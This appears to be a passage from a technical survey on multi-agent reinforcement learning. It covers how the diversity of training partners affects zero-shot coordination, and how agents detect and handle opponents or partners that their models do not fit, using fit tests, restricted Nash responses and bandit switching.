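A partner who always plays C earns 6 with a teammate who plays C and only 4 with anyone else, so an ego agent should practise with all three kinds of partner. Suppose the builder rates a population of three partners by adding up what each earns with its intended teammate, then subtracting $\alpha$ times what each earns with the others' teammates. A population with one partner each for A, B and C gets a rating of $22 - 16\alpha$. A population with one A partner and two B partners gets $22 - 12\alpha$, which is higher for every positive $\alpha$, so a builder who follows this rating would choose a second B partner over a C partner.

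Rahman and colleagues aim instead for the minimum coverage set, the smallest set of policies that contains a best response to every possible partner. Their algorithm, L-BRDiv, requires each partner and its own teammate to do better, by a small margin, than any mismatched pair that includes either of them, which rules out duplicates. L-BRDiv found all three partners in the game above, while the two adversarial methods tested against it found two. Ego agents trained on its partners also did better with unfamiliar hand-written partners in three of four games. In the fourth, partners that aim for different targets earn nothing together, and adversarial diversity worked about as well.

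The Open-Ended Opponent Modeling framework (OEOM) of Jing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An Open-Ended Learning Framework for Opponent Modeling*, keeps generating opponents that vary in both strength and style. Six policies train by playing one another, and a copy of the strongest periodically replaces the weakest. At each step, policy $k$ also receives a bonus proportional to

$$\log q(k \mid h_t) - \log q(k \mid h_{t-1})$$

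where $h_t$ is its play so far and $q$ is a classifier's estimate of the probability that policy $k$ produced it. A policy therefore earns more by acting in ways that make it easier to identify. In the main experiments, 25 rounds of this gave 150 opponents. The researchers ranked them by how well they did against a best response and kept every fifth, which left 30 opponents ranging from weak to strong.

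In *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes many descriptions of ways to play a game, such as being a cook who specializes in putting onions into pots, and picks the best ones. It translates each into a program and revises the program after feedback on recorded play. The researchers measure diversity by converting each description into a vector $e_k$ of length 1 and averaging the distance $\sqrt{2(1 - e_k^\top e_\ell)}$ over all pairs. The distance is 0 for identical descriptions and 1.41 for descriptions with perpendicular vectors.

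Diverse descriptions don't guarantee diverse behaviour. The language model that had written the programs checked recordings of them and judged that they followed their descriptions 66% of the time on average. The alternative, training a network on a reward function that a language model wrote for each description, scored 43%.

### Evidence that breadth helps

Memory limits the size of most populations because each member is a separate network. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games*, Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025) reduce the memory needed with ScaPT, in which all the partners share most of one network and each has its own small output module. A penalty discourages different modules from favouring the same action. To compare methods fairly, they built the MEP and TrajeDi populations with the same sharing. The table gives average scores out of 25 in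 five-player Hanabi, with partners trained with four ordinary self-play algorithms.

| Population size | TrajeDi | MEP | ScaPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.71 | 7.08 | 6.18 |
| 5 | 8.38 | 8.84 | 11.35 |
| 8 | 9.86 | 10.48 | 11.39 |
| 15 | 9.01 | 8.25 | 9.10 |

Going from two training partners to five helped every method, and going from five to eight helped less. At 15 partners, all the scores fell. Some of these drops could be noise, since each score comes from four training runs and has an uncertainty of up to 1.8 points. But MEP agents also got worse at playing with independently trained MEP agents, falling from 10.98 to 6.78, with uncertainties below 0.4. The training setup, rather than too much variety, could be the cause. Training lasted the same number of epochs at every population size, so each of the 15 partners probably got less practice, and all of them had to share one network.

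In the two-player game, the three methods that train a population of five scored between 14.1 and 16.0 with the same kinds of stranger, compared with 7.7 for plain self-play. The differences between the three were well within the uncertainty of about 3 points, so having a population mattered much more than which diversity bonus it used. But a population wasn't essential, because Other-Play, which doesn't train one but prevents agents from relying on arbitrary symmetries, scored 13.5.

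The number of partners in a training population can also overstate its diversity. When Hui and colleagues removed ScaPT's penalty, the five partners soon chose the same action in nearly every situation, and the ego agent did worse with unfamiliar partners.

Teiletche and colleagues varied the number of distinct training partners in Overcooked while keeping the amount of training fixed. They filled a pool of eight places with one, two, three, four, six or eight distinct PopGen partners, repeating partners as needed. For each number, they generated five new populations and trained an ego agent on each. With one or two distinct partners, every ego agent scored about zero with at least one test partner. With three or more, the average worst score was much higher, reaching 39. The average score over all test partners rose by 34% from three partners to four, then levelled off.

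A worst-case score is very sensitive to gaps in the training population. Suppose strangers play one of four roles and a builder draws training partners at random, with each role equally likely. Four partners cover all the roles only 9% of the time, eight cover them 62% of the time and 16 cover them 96% of the time. A language model that deliberately writes four partners with different roles could cover them all. The number four probably reflects the game, though, since the researchers divide the work in Overcooked into four jobs and tested with four partners. A builder shouldn't expect four to be enough elsewhere.

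The next table compares worst scores across four games. In the rendezvous game, two agents have to meet at one of four landmarks. In this version of predator-prey, they can catch rabbits alone or work together to catch stags, which are worth more. CoMeDi is a form of adversarial diversity.

| Training population | Rendezvous | Foraging | Predator-prey | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopGen | 1.41 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 31.2 |
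| CoMeDi | 1.40 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 11.2 |
| MEP | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 2.3 |
| FCP | 0.00 | 0.73 | 1.07 | 0.0 |
| Self-play, several seeds | 0.00 | 0.71 | 1.04 | 0.0 |

PopGen has the highest worst score in every game, but its lead is clear only in predator-prey. In Overcooked, the standard deviation over five runs was 44.6, larger than the average. FCP's zeros arose because most of its partners had learned to fetch onions, so an ego agent trained with them never put an onion in a pot. It then failed with a partner who didn't do that job either.

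The test partners were hand-written programs with distinct roles. PopGen's training partners were also programs with distinct roles, while the other training populations were neural networks, so the test partners may have been more familiar to the ego agents trained with PopGen than to the others.

Jing and colleagues gave every method 30 training opponents, so OEOM's results concern the kind of variety more than the amount. They trained five types of ego agent on each population and tested them over 900 games, switching opponents every ten games. The unseen opponents came in three levels of strength. In predator-prey, foraging and Overcooked, ego agents trained on OEOM's opponents generally earned higher rewards against unseen opponents than those trained on 30 hand-written scripts or on opponents from 30 self-play runs. Removing either OEOM's pressure for strength or its bonus for style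 generally reduced the benefit.

The researchers also varied the number of OEOM opponents from 6 to 42. Returns against unseen opponents generally rose as the number grew, most steadily for their own in-context transformer, though some of the older methods got worse in predator-prey. As a control, the researchers trained an agent without an opponent model to imitate best responses from the current situation alone. Most of the older methods beat this agent during training but often did worse than it against unseen opponents, so an opponent model can hurt performance when the opponent is unfamiliar.

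### The most varied population came last

Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) set out to build a very diverse population and found that it didn't help. Their paper appears in *ToM4AI 2026*, an anthology edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues. The researchers used quality diversity (QD) search, which looks for the best team of each kind, and defined the kinds by three counts: onions picked up, dishes picked up and ingredients put into pots. Each count ran from 0 to 10 in ten intervals, which makes a grid of 1,000 cells, and the search kept the highest-scoring team it found for each.

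They compared this population with four others from ZSC-Eval, a toolkit for testing zero-shot coordination. Each of those four had 36 agents. For every population, they trained ego agents from three random seeds, then tested them with unseen partners. The table gives averages over six Overcooked layouts.

| Population | Score with unseen partners | Partner-swap measure | Skill variance | Joint dispersion | Event dispersion |
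|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSP | 0.51 | 32.81 | 14.32 | 9.22 | 8.61 |
| MEP | 0.47 | 9.82 | 16.97 | 7.50 | 6.65 |
| TrajeDi | 0.46 | 6.59 | 16.24 | 7.99 | 7.24 |
| FCP | 0.38 | 11.84 | 16.36 | 8.20 | 7.46 |
| QD | 0.24 | −8.55 | 4.77 | 10.72 | 10.34 |

Skill variance measures how much the teams' returns differ. Event dispersion measures how much their counts of completed sub-tasks vary. It is the sum of the log variances along the five directions of greatest spread. By this measure, the QD population spreads about 19% more widely in each direction than the HSP population. Joint dispersion is the same measure applied to returns and sub-task counts together.

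None of these measures predicted the score with unseen partners well. The rank correlation was 0.3 for skill variance and −0.4 for both dispersion measures. It was 0.7 for the partner-swap measure, which the researchers designed to test whether an ego agent adapts to its partner. The ego agent plays the first half of an episode with training partner $i$ and the second half with training partner $j$, for an average return of $J_{ij}$. If it plays the whole episode with $i$, the return is $J_{ii}$. The loss from the swap is

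$$\Delta_{ij} = J_{ii} - J_{ij}$$

and the measure is the average over all pairs. Suppose the ego agent has noticed that its partner loads the pots and has taken over the serving. If a partner who also likes to serve takes the first one's place, nobody loads the pots until the ego agent notices. An ego agent that plays the same way with everyone has no such adjustment to make.

Differences in the partners' skill mostly cancel out. If the ego agent ignored its partners and each half of the episode added separately to the return, the return would be $J_{ij} = a_i + b_j$, and the average loss over all pairs would be zero. But the two halves do affect each other. A partner who fills pots followed by one who serves soup may deliver more than either would alone, and the QD partners differed in which of these jobs they did. This could explain why the QD population's result is below zero, which ignoring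 the partners would not explain by itself. Hedayatian and colleagues read the result as a sign that the ego agent might have learned a partner-independent policy, which is plausible but can't be established with this measure.

The correlations are based on five populations. If the rankings were unrelated, a rank correlation of 0.7 or more would occur by chance 12% of the time, and one of −0.4 or less 26% of the time. The correlations also depend heavily on the QD population. Without it, the correlation changes from −0.4 to 0.2 for event dispersion and falls from 0.7 to 0.4 for the partner-swap measure. Among MEP, TrajeDi and FCP, the population with the largest loss from swaps had the lowest score.

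The choice of test partners probably favoured HSP. ZSC-Eval trains its test partners with random rewards for sub-tasks, much as HSP does, and then selects the ones that differ most. HSP may therefore have come first because its training partners resembled the test partners, an advantage ACB may also have had in Melting Pot. This doesn't explain why the QD population did so much worse than MEP, TrajeDi and FCP, whose training partners came from other methods.

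The QD population was also narrower than its event dispersion suggests. Its skill variance was about a third of that in the other populations, partly because those include agents from early in training. All its teams started from one pre-trained agent, and the search changed only the last layer of the network, so the teams may have shared habits of movement or timing that the sub-task counts don't capture. High event dispersion was also almost guaranteed, because the search used some of the same counts that event dispersion measures. The experiment is good evidence that a population can be diverse on one measure and still make a poor training set, but much weaker evidence that breadth in general doesn't help.

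### What could reconcile the results

One explanation is that only some differences between partners change the help they need. A cook who picks up three onions and one who picks up eight occupy different cells in the QD grid, but they may need the same help. The PopGen and HSP partners are more likely to need different help, because some of them leave a whole job to their teammate. To check whether a difference matters, a builder can train a best response to each of two partners and then swap the responses. If the responses are interchangeable, an ego agent gains little from practising with both partners.

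The partners' predictability may matter too. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2024) argue in *Diversifying Training Pool Predictability for Zero-shot Coordination* that an agent will form fixed habits if it trains only with very predictable partners, and will learn to work alone if it trains with random ones. They train an observer to predict each partner's next action and intention, then select partners with a range of prediction losses, preferring versions from later in training. In their Overcooked experiments, agents trained with these partners cooperated better with unseen partners than agents trained with other diversity methods.

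Prediction loss alone doesn't distinguish a partner who acts at random from one with consistent but unusual habits, and the ego agent can adapt only to the second. A better criterion might be how much the observer's loss falls once it has seen some of the partner's play. The loss would barely fall for a random partner, because its past moves don't help predict its next one. Measuring this drop for the five populations in Hedayatian and colleagues' study would show whether the QD partners gave an ego agent anything to learn from.

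The ego agent may also fail to use the variety among its training partners. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* illustrates this with a signalling game of 16 rounds. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and chooses one of four signals. Bob sees the signal and either guesses the number or passes. He gains a point for a right guess, loses one for a wrong guess, and scores zero if he passes. After each round he learns the number. Each Alice has her own code, one of 24 possible.

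If all the codes are equally common, a Bob who always assumes the same one loses half a point per round on average, so without adapting he can do no better than pass every time. A Bob who remembers each signal's meaning can pass on the first three new signals and get everything else right, for about 13 points. Yet in the experiment, a single network trained with many Alices adapted poorly, and it fell further behind as the number of training partners grew. The researchers think such a network learns one compromise policy because that is easier than learning to adapt.

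Their alternative is to train several specialists. They first calculate how well two training partners, $A$ and $B$, can exchange teammates:

$$s(A,B) = \frac{J(A_1,B_2) + J(B_1,A_2)}{J(A_1,A_2) + J(B_1,B_2)}$$

$A_1$ and $A_2$ are the two agents that trained together as pair $A$, and $J$ is their average return. An algorithm groups pairs with high similarity, and the researchers train one best response for each group. During play, observer networks estimate the partner's intentions. One observer has trained on all the groups, and the others have trained on one group each. The ego agent uses the best response for the group whose observer's estimates are closest to those of the observer trained on all the groups.

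With ten training partners, the specialists did at least as well as a single best response in six of seven Overcooked layouts, and in all seven when the agents could see only part of the kitchen. In the hardest layout, increasing the number of training partners from 5 to 75 improved both methods' performance with unseen partners, but the specialists improved more. A single best response can therefore benefit from a larger population, even if it doesn't make full use of one.

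The test partners came from the same process as the training partners, with new random rewards, so they were new but not very different. The selection step could go wrong with a partner that belongs to none of the groups. It compares the observers' outputs with one another, not with the partner's later actions, so the outputs can agree closely and all be wrong.

### Varying the environment as well

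Training can vary the environment as well as the partners. In *Quantifying the Effects of Environment and Population Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021) found that training on many generated levels improved performance on new levels but sometimes reduced it on the training levels. Training with varied co-players helped in some games but not in others.

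Zhang and colleagues varied both the partners and the kitchens, with a method called Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP). They trained six partners by self-play on many generated kitchens and saved versions from early, middle and late in training. The ego agent then trained with these partners on generated kitchens while learning to predict the next state of the game. On the five standard Overcooked layouts, CECP agents paired with independently trained copies scored higher than FCP, MEP and CoMeDi agents paired in the same way, even though CECP agents had not trained on these layouts and the others had. On 100 new layouts, the agents that had trained on a single layout failed.

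In the five original layouts, CECP's partners were the least diverse of the four populations by the standard measure, the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between partners' choices of action. This was 0.30 for CECP, 0.31 for FCP, 0.34 for MEP and 0.43 for CoMeDi. As in Hedayatian and colleagues' study, a population that was less diverse in a given kitchen produced a better ego agent, but CECP's ego agent also had the advantages of practising in many kitchens and learning to predict the game. Without the prediction task, it did worse with independently trained partners.

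The researchers also tested six kinds of agent with 73 people, each of whom played one episode with every kind in one of two layouts. CECP scored significantly higher than all the others, and participants rated it the most adaptable. This comparison is fairer than most above because none of the methods had trained on these people or on partners built to resemble the test set. But the episodes lasted only 200 steps, and we can't tell from two kitchens how well the result would carry over to another task.

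Training with varied partners seems to have affected what the ego agent learned about others. A simple classifier could identify from a CECP agent's internal state whether its partner came from early, middle or late in training, and the classifier became more accurate as the episode went on. The same classifier failed on an agent that had trained on many kitchens but only with itself. The CECP agent also used this information. In one situation, it usually added its onion to the nearest pot if its partner was skilled, but preferred to walk to another pot and complete a soup there if its partner was weak.

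### Choosing a population for a given use

Someone building a robot to hand parts to workers on an assembly line could start by listing how workers differ and what each difference requires of the robot. A slow worker needs the part later, and a left-handed one needs it on the other side. The order in which workers glance at their tools may vary just as much, but the robot doesn't need to respond to it. If recordings of real workers exist, they are the best guide to which differences are common.

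The builder can then use simulation to find redundant candidate partners, by training a best response to each candidate and testing every response with every candidate. If the response trained for worker A does as well with worker B as the response trained for B, then B adds little to the ego agent's training. If the responses trained for other candidates all do badly with B, B should stay in, unless B can't do the job or sabotages everyone. Weaker versions of the useful partners are also worth including, because real strangers vary in skill and a search for good teams can miss that variation, as the QD population shows.

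The training population is probably large enough when adding partners no longer raises the worst score on a separate set of validation partners. The validation partners should come from a different source, such as hand-written programs if the training partners are neural networks. If the worst score falls as the population grows, the builder should first check whether training time per partner has dropped and whether the network is too small.

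If the partners need different responses but swapping them halfway through an episode doesn't lower the ego agent's performance, the agent has probably learned one policy for all of them. Training with more partners is unlikely to fix that. Adding a prediction task or training several specialists may work better. If the agent's workplace changes from day to day, its training environments should change too.

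An observer needs a different training population, because two workers who require the same response from a robot may still move differently. An observer trained on only one of them will predict the other badly. The population should include agents that differ in everything that affects the behaviour the observer has to predict, in roughly the proportions it will meet, with some weight reserved for rare kinds. To decide whether a new kind of agent belongs, the builder can train the observer without it and then measure the log loss on agents of that kind. If the loss stays high even after the observer has seen plenty of their behaviour during the test, they should be added to the population.

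## Recognising an agent the model does not fit, and what to do then

Even after training on a broad population, an observer will sometimes meet an agent outside it, and its posterior may not show this. Suppose an observer of traffic knows two types of driver, polite drivers, who give way at narrow junctions with probability 0.9, and pushy drivers, who do so with probability 0.1. The observer sees one driver give way 12 times out of 20. The odds that the driver is polite are multiplied by 9 each time the driver gives way and divided by 9 each time the driver doesn't. If the odds start even, they end at $9^{12-8} = 6{,}561$ to 1, a posterior of 99.98%. Yet a polite driver would have given way about 18 times, so "polite" fits poorly, and its posterior is high only because "pushy" fits even worse.

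A posterior only ranks the known types against one another. In *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015) check whether the most probable type fits the observed agent by asking how often an agent of that type would behave as this one did.

### Testing a model against its own predictions

For the polite type, this is a sum of binomial probabilities:

$$P(X \le 12) = \sum_{k=0}^{12} \binom{20}{k}\, 0.9^k\, 0.1^{20-k} \approx 0.0004$$

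A polite driver would give way 12 times or fewer in only about one case in 2,400, so the polite type is a poor description of this driver. A builder who wants an automatic alarm has to choose a cut-off in advance. The table shows the effect of each cut-off after 20 observations.

| Reject "polite" if the driver gives way at most | False alarms for polite drivers | Detection of drivers who give way 60% of the time | Detection of drivers who give way 80% of the time |
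|---|---|---|---|
| 15 times | 4.3% | 95% | 37% |
| 14 times | 1.1% | 87% | 20% |
| 13 times | 0.2% | 75% | 9% |
| 12 times | 0.04% | 58% | 3% |

A stricter cut-off causes fewer false alarms but misses more unfamiliar drivers. If unfamiliar drivers are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. For example, if one driver in a hundred gives way 60% of the time and the rest are polite, more than half of the alarms at a cut-off of 14 are false.

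In most applications the predicted probabilities change from step to step, so a single binomial calculation won't do. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's test handles this by simulation:

1. At each step, take the model's action probabilities given the real history, and draw simulated actions from them. This builds up one reference sequence and, in most of their experiments, 50 others.
2. Score each sequence by how well it matches the predictions. One score divides the probability of the action taken by the probability of the likeliest action, then averages over all steps.
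3. Calculate how far the score of each of the 50 sequences is from the reference score. This shows how much scores vary when the model is right.
4. Fit a curve to these differences, and reject the model if the real agent's difference falls where the curve is below 1% of its peak.

The researchers first tried the test on simulated agents whose action probabilities varied at random from step to step. Over 10,000 steps, the test was right at close to 100% of steps, both when the model was correct and when it was wrong. That figure is little evidence of how the test performed in the first twenty steps. It also doesn't measure how often a correct model was rejected at least once, which matters if a single rejection makes the ego agent abandon its model.

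The test needs a suitable score. One of the three scores compared the agent's overall action frequencies with the model's average prediction. Used alone, it did very badly at exposing wrong models, because the overall frequencies of all these random agents evened out in the long run. Log loss can also miss a wrong model. If an observer always predicts 50% for the alternating agent, its loss is exactly what it would be if the prediction were right. Counting repeated actions exposes the error, since 20 tosses of a fair coin have only a 1 in 524,288 chance of never giving the same result twice in a row.

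The test was also worse at detecting wrong models of agents that react to the ego agent. Some of these agents were decision trees, in which each branch corresponds to a different course of play by the ego agent. If the model is wrong only about branches that the ego agent's play never reaches, no test on the observed actions can detect the error. Detection improved considerably when the ego agent acted at random, but random play usually earns less reward.

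### Ensembles and calibration

Another approach is to train several observers from different random seeds and measure how much they disagree. If observer $m$ of $M$ predicts the distribution $p_m$, a common measure is

$$H\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m\Big) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)$$

where $H$ is entropy, the log loss that a forecaster expects from its own prediction. If four observers all give "left" and "right" 50% each, the disagreement is zero. They agree that the agent is erratic. If two of them are 99% sure of "left" and two are 99% sure of "right", the average prediction is the same, but the disagreement is 0.64 nats. The training data evidently left this case open.

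Disagreement between observers is an imperfect warning that an agent is unfamiliar. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar conditions in reinforcement learning, recommends treating it as a sign of the models' uncertainty rather than a complete anomaly score. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) notes that variance between models alone can't distinguish irreducible noise from a real shift. Observers trained on the same population can also make the same mistakes. For example, all four could be equally sure, wrongly, that the agent heading for a corner of the maze wants the orange object beside it.

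In *Trajectory-Class-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents given an unfamiliar task assigned it to the closest class they had trained on. Their confidence dropped only when the task resembled none of the classes, so a confidence threshold such as 50% would have flagged only those tasks. If the same holds for models of other agents, a threshold will fail to flag the unfamiliar agents that most resemble familiar ones.

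A builder can check an observer's calibration before using it. An observer is calibrated if the actions it gives a 90% probability happen 90% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration on training agents may not hold for unfamiliar ones, so the builder needs to check it on held-out agents, each separately. For example, if one agent takes the predicted action every time and another takes it 80% of the time, a prediction of 90% matches their average but is wrong for both.

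Direct evidence on unfamiliar agents is scarce. *Kernel-Based Metrics Learning for Uncertain Opponent Vehicle Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Racing* (2026) tested a predictor of a rival car's path on a driver that made way for the ego car, a policy absent from training. The new method had a lower log loss on this driver than the version without its main addition. The improvement could come from better predictions of the path as well as from better estimates of uncertainty, and it doesn't show that the predictor could have flagged the driver as unfamiliar.

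### Exploiting a model without relying on it

Once a test has rejected the model, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy suggest forming another hypothesis or falling back on a default such as a maximin strategy, which has the best worst-case payoff. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, this is also a Nash equilibrium strategy. It guarantees at least that payoff against any opponent, but it earns less against a weak one than a best response would.

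Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, found a compromise called the restricted Nash response. It is the best strategy against an opponent who has to follow the model with probability $p$ and is otherwise free to do as much damage as possible:

$$\max_{\sigma}\;\Big[\,p\,u(\sigma, \text{model}) + (1-p)\,\min_{\tau} u(\sigma, \tau)\Big]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the ego agent's strategy, $\tau$ is any strategy of the opponent, and $u$ is the ego agent's expected payoff. Take rock-paper-scissors with a model that predicts the opponent will always play rock. Solving the formula gives one of three strategies, depending on $p$.

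| $p$ | Restricted Nash response | Payoff if the model is right | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Each move a third of the time | 0 | 0 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Paper two thirds of the time, rock one third | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| Above 2/3 | Always paper | 1 | −1 |

The middle strategy earns two thirds of the possible gain at a third of the risk. Choosing at random between the equilibrium and "always paper", with the same worst case of −0.33, would earn only 0.33 from an opponent who always plays rock. Johanson and colleagues prove that no strategy with an equally good worst case earns more against the model than a restricted Nash response. In poker, the trade-off curve had the same shape, so giving up a little of the gain greatly reduced the risk.

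The builder chooses $p$ and shouldn't set it to the p-value from a test of fit. That p-value is the probability of behaviour at least this surprising if the model is right, not the probability that the model is right.

For their main test, Johanson and colleagues built counter-strategies to seven poker programs and played each counter-strategy against all seven programs and a near-equilibrium program. They chose $p$ so that the worst-case loss was about 100 thousandths of a small bet per hand. The table uses that unit, and its last column is calculated from their results.

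| Program modelled | Strategy | Against that program | Average against the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| A60 (very weak) | Approximate best response | 2,170 | −472 |
| A60 (very weak) | Restricted Nash response | 582 | 7 |
| A60 (very weak) | Near-equilibrium | 93 | 51 |
| PsOpti4 (fairly strong) | Approximate best response | 137 | −167 |
| PsOpti4 (fairly strong) | Restricted Nash response | 85 | 37 |
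| PsOpti4 (fairly strong) | Near-equilibrium | 36 | 59 |

The best responses lost heavily when the model was wrong, while the restricted responses still won slightly. But for all seven programs, the near-equilibrium strategy did better than the restricted response against the opponents the model didn't describe.

An ego agent can reduce that disadvantage by switching between several restricted responses. The researchers gave an adaptive player four of them to use in 1,000-hand matches. A bandit algorithm chose among them, favouring the response that had done best so far but still trying the others. Against two independently developed programs that had played no part in training, this player won more than the near-equilibrium strategy, while a player that switched between four best responses did poorly. Two programs make a small test, but unlike many of the test agents in later work, they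 didn't come from the process that produced the training agents.

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) combines restricted responses with a statistical test. Its poker agent starts with an equilibrium strategy and tracks how often the opponent takes each action in 12 kinds of situation. It uses confidence intervals that stay valid however often it checks them, so the chance of any false alarm in a whole match is at most 5%. The agent adds a deviation to its model only when the interval lies clearly away from the equilibrium frequency. It then calculates a restricted response and, before playing it, the most any opponent could win against it. If this exceeds a preset limit, the agent uses a smaller $p$.

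A wrong model can therefore reduce the agent's winnings but can't push its expected loss beyond the budget. In Leduc hold'em, a small poker game, the method gained 6.2 times as much as a rule that waits for enough evidence before switching fully to exploitation. Mixing equilibrium play with a best response, using the same opponent model, exceeded the budget about 14-fold, for the same reason that the coin toss did badly in rock-paper-scissors. The guarantee holds only in two-player zero-sum games small enough to search completely.

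### Choosing by results

Fu, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Greedy when Sure and Conservative when Uncertain about the Opponents*, switch between two policies without testing the model. Their method, GSCU, learns embeddings of opponents' policies in advance and trains one policy that takes the embedding as input. During play, it keeps a posterior over the current opponent's embedding. An adversarial bandit algorithm then chooses between a greedy policy, which responds to the current estimate, and a fixed conservative policy. The algorithm's guarantee holds even if the opponent keeps changing. Fu and colleagues derive a better bound on regret (the shortfall from the best choice in hindsight) than for using either policy throughout, and GSCU beat earlier methods on standard benchmarks.

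An advantage of choosing by results is that confusing two types of opponent doesn't matter if they call for the same response. Classification accuracy, as *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (2026) notes, ignores how much harm different mistakes do. The disadvantage is that the bandit learns from noisy returns and has to keep trying the worse policy to find out that it is worse. Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Best of Both Worlds*, show how to limit this loss in zero-sum games with value zero. Their algorithm risks only a constant total loss, however long the match, while still competing with the best fixed strategy in hindsight, provided it has a safe strategy that plays every action with nonzero probability.

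### Worst cases outside zero-sum games

Drivers have their own goals and rarely try to cause harm, but a full maximin plan would treat every other driver as an attacker and might never set off. *Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System* (Zhu and Lin, 2025) compares planners that update their beliefs about other agents with "safe agents" that apply worst-case reasoning only to the next step. A safe agent rules out any move that another agent could turn into a collision, then takes the remaining move that leaves it closest to its goal. It can get stuck forever behind an agent that has stopped, so an enhanced version treats any agent that has stood still for long enough as an obstacle and goes around it.

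The table shows average path lengths on a 12-by-12 grid with four agents, where a collision counts as 48 steps. The belief-updating planner assumes each other agent is heading for some fixed square, apart from occasional random moves. "Chasing" agents break that assumption because they sometimes pursue the planner.

| Planner | Mostly goal-directed agents | Chasing agents |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path, ignoring others | 13.4 | 20.9 |
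| Belief updating with tree search | 8.3 | 13.7 |
| Safe agent | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Enhanced safe agent | 8.4 | 11.8 |

Updating beliefs worked no better than the enhanced safe agent's one-step rule with goal-directed agents, and worse with chasing agents. Path lengths varied a lot between runs, however. On a smaller map with one other agent, a planner that updated its beliefs and re-solved the whole problem at every step did slightly better than the safe agents, even against chasers (5.0 steps compared with 5.2). Zhu and Lin's planners use either detailed beliefs or the one-step rule. A planner could combine the two by using beliefs while they pass a test of fit and switching to the one-step rule when they fail.

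In *Safe Equilibrium*, Ganzfried (2022) proposes a compromise for games in general, which assumes that the other players behave rationally with a specified probability and arbitrarily otherwise. The builder still has to choose the probability, and computing an exact solution is intractable for large games.

### When the other agent is a partner

A cooperative task may have no safe policy to fall back on. Suppose two people carrying a table must choose the same one of $k$ doors. Whatever rule the ego agent follows, some partner will match it at most $1/k$ of the time, so choosing at random gives the best guarantee. With four doors, a random choice succeeds 25% of the time, while an ego agent that knew its partner's habit could succeed every time. An ego agent that rejects all its hypotheses about a partner therefore gives up most of its chance of success, and it may do better with the least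 bad hypothesis.

TALENTS, from Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, takes that approach. A network learns to summarize play in Overcooked by predicting cooks' next actions, and an algorithm groups the summaries into $K$ clusters, each standing for a type of partner. The ego agent trains with partners generated from each cluster. In use, it gives every cluster a weight $w_c$ and updates the weights after each of the partner's actions:

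$$\tilde{w}_c = \frac{w_c\, e^{-\eta \ell_c}}{\sum_j w_j\, e^{-\eta \ell_j}}, \qquad w_c \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\tilde{w}_c + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

Here $\ell_c$ is the log loss of cluster $c$'s prediction, $\eta$ is a learning rate, and $\alpha$ is the share of the weight that the algorithm spreads evenly over all clusters. With $\eta = 1$ and $\alpha = 0$, this is Bayes' rule. The even share keeps every weight from falling to almost nothing, so the agent can switch clusters quickly. Suppose there are two clusters, and each of the partner's first 100 actions favours cluster A by 4 to 1, while each later action favours cluster B by 4 to 1. Under Bayes' rule, B takes the lead only after 101 of the later actions, and raising $\alpha$ to 0.01 reduces this to four.

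When the researchers swapped the partner halfway through an episode, a version without the even share never recovered from its bias towards the original partner, and its reward dropped. With held-out simulated partners, TALENTS scored an average of 431 over four kitchens, compared with 323 for GAMMA, another method that generates training partners, and 195 for a single best response to the population. These partners came from the same process as some of the training partners, so a study with 119 people is better evidence about unfamiliar partners. In that study, TALENTS again achieved significantly higher team scores than both alternatives.

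TALENTS did worst in the kitchen that forces a strict division of labour, where it scored 28 and the single best response scored 70. Li and colleagues suspect that preparing for many kinds of partner, including poor ones, hurts performance when each cook has to stick to one role.

They also say that with a truly novel partner, performance falls no lower than that of the best response to the closest training strategy. That strategy may be a bad match, as with the transformers that settle on the nearest known opponent, and a builder can't tell this from the weights. The builder could add a test of how well the leading cluster predicts the partner's actions. If the test fails, the agent could slow down, ask the partner, or do the jobs that need no coordination.

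### Feigned types, short encounters and the cost of caution

An opponent can behave like a familiar type until the ego agent starts to exploit it, then switch. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) gives the example of a poker player who plays conservatively at first and turns aggressive once they suspect the other player has adapted. The player may not have planned this from the start. They may have played cautiously because of bad cards and only later noticed how cautious they looked.

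A long record of familiar behaviour makes such a switch harder to detect. Suppose a driver gives way 162 times out of 180, the rate expected of the polite type, and then only 12 times out of the next 20. A polite driver would give way 174 times or fewer out of 200 about 10% of the time, so a test on the whole record would not detect the change. Testing only the last 20 actions would detect it, but repeated tests on short windows produce more false alarms.

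*SafeAdapt-Poker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares an opponent's recent actions with its earlier ones and returns to a fixed reference policy when they differ too much. It also limits the agent's total departure from that policy over a session, so an opponent can't lure it away indefinitely. In Leduc hold'em, the agent increased its expected winnings against weak opponents by 0.072 and lost 0.013 against the worst opponent in the test. The detector would miss an unfamiliar opponent that behaves consistently from the start, because it detects changes in behaviour, not a poor fit between the model and the opponent.

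In games that aren't zero-sum, adapting can also give the other agent an incentive to exploit the one that adapts, as it did in the prisoner's dilemma. DiGiovanni and Tewari (2022), in *Balancing adaptability and non-exploitability in repeated games*, remove this incentive with an algorithm that adapts to several classes of opponent but switches to enforcing a fair outcome when there is evidence of exploitation.

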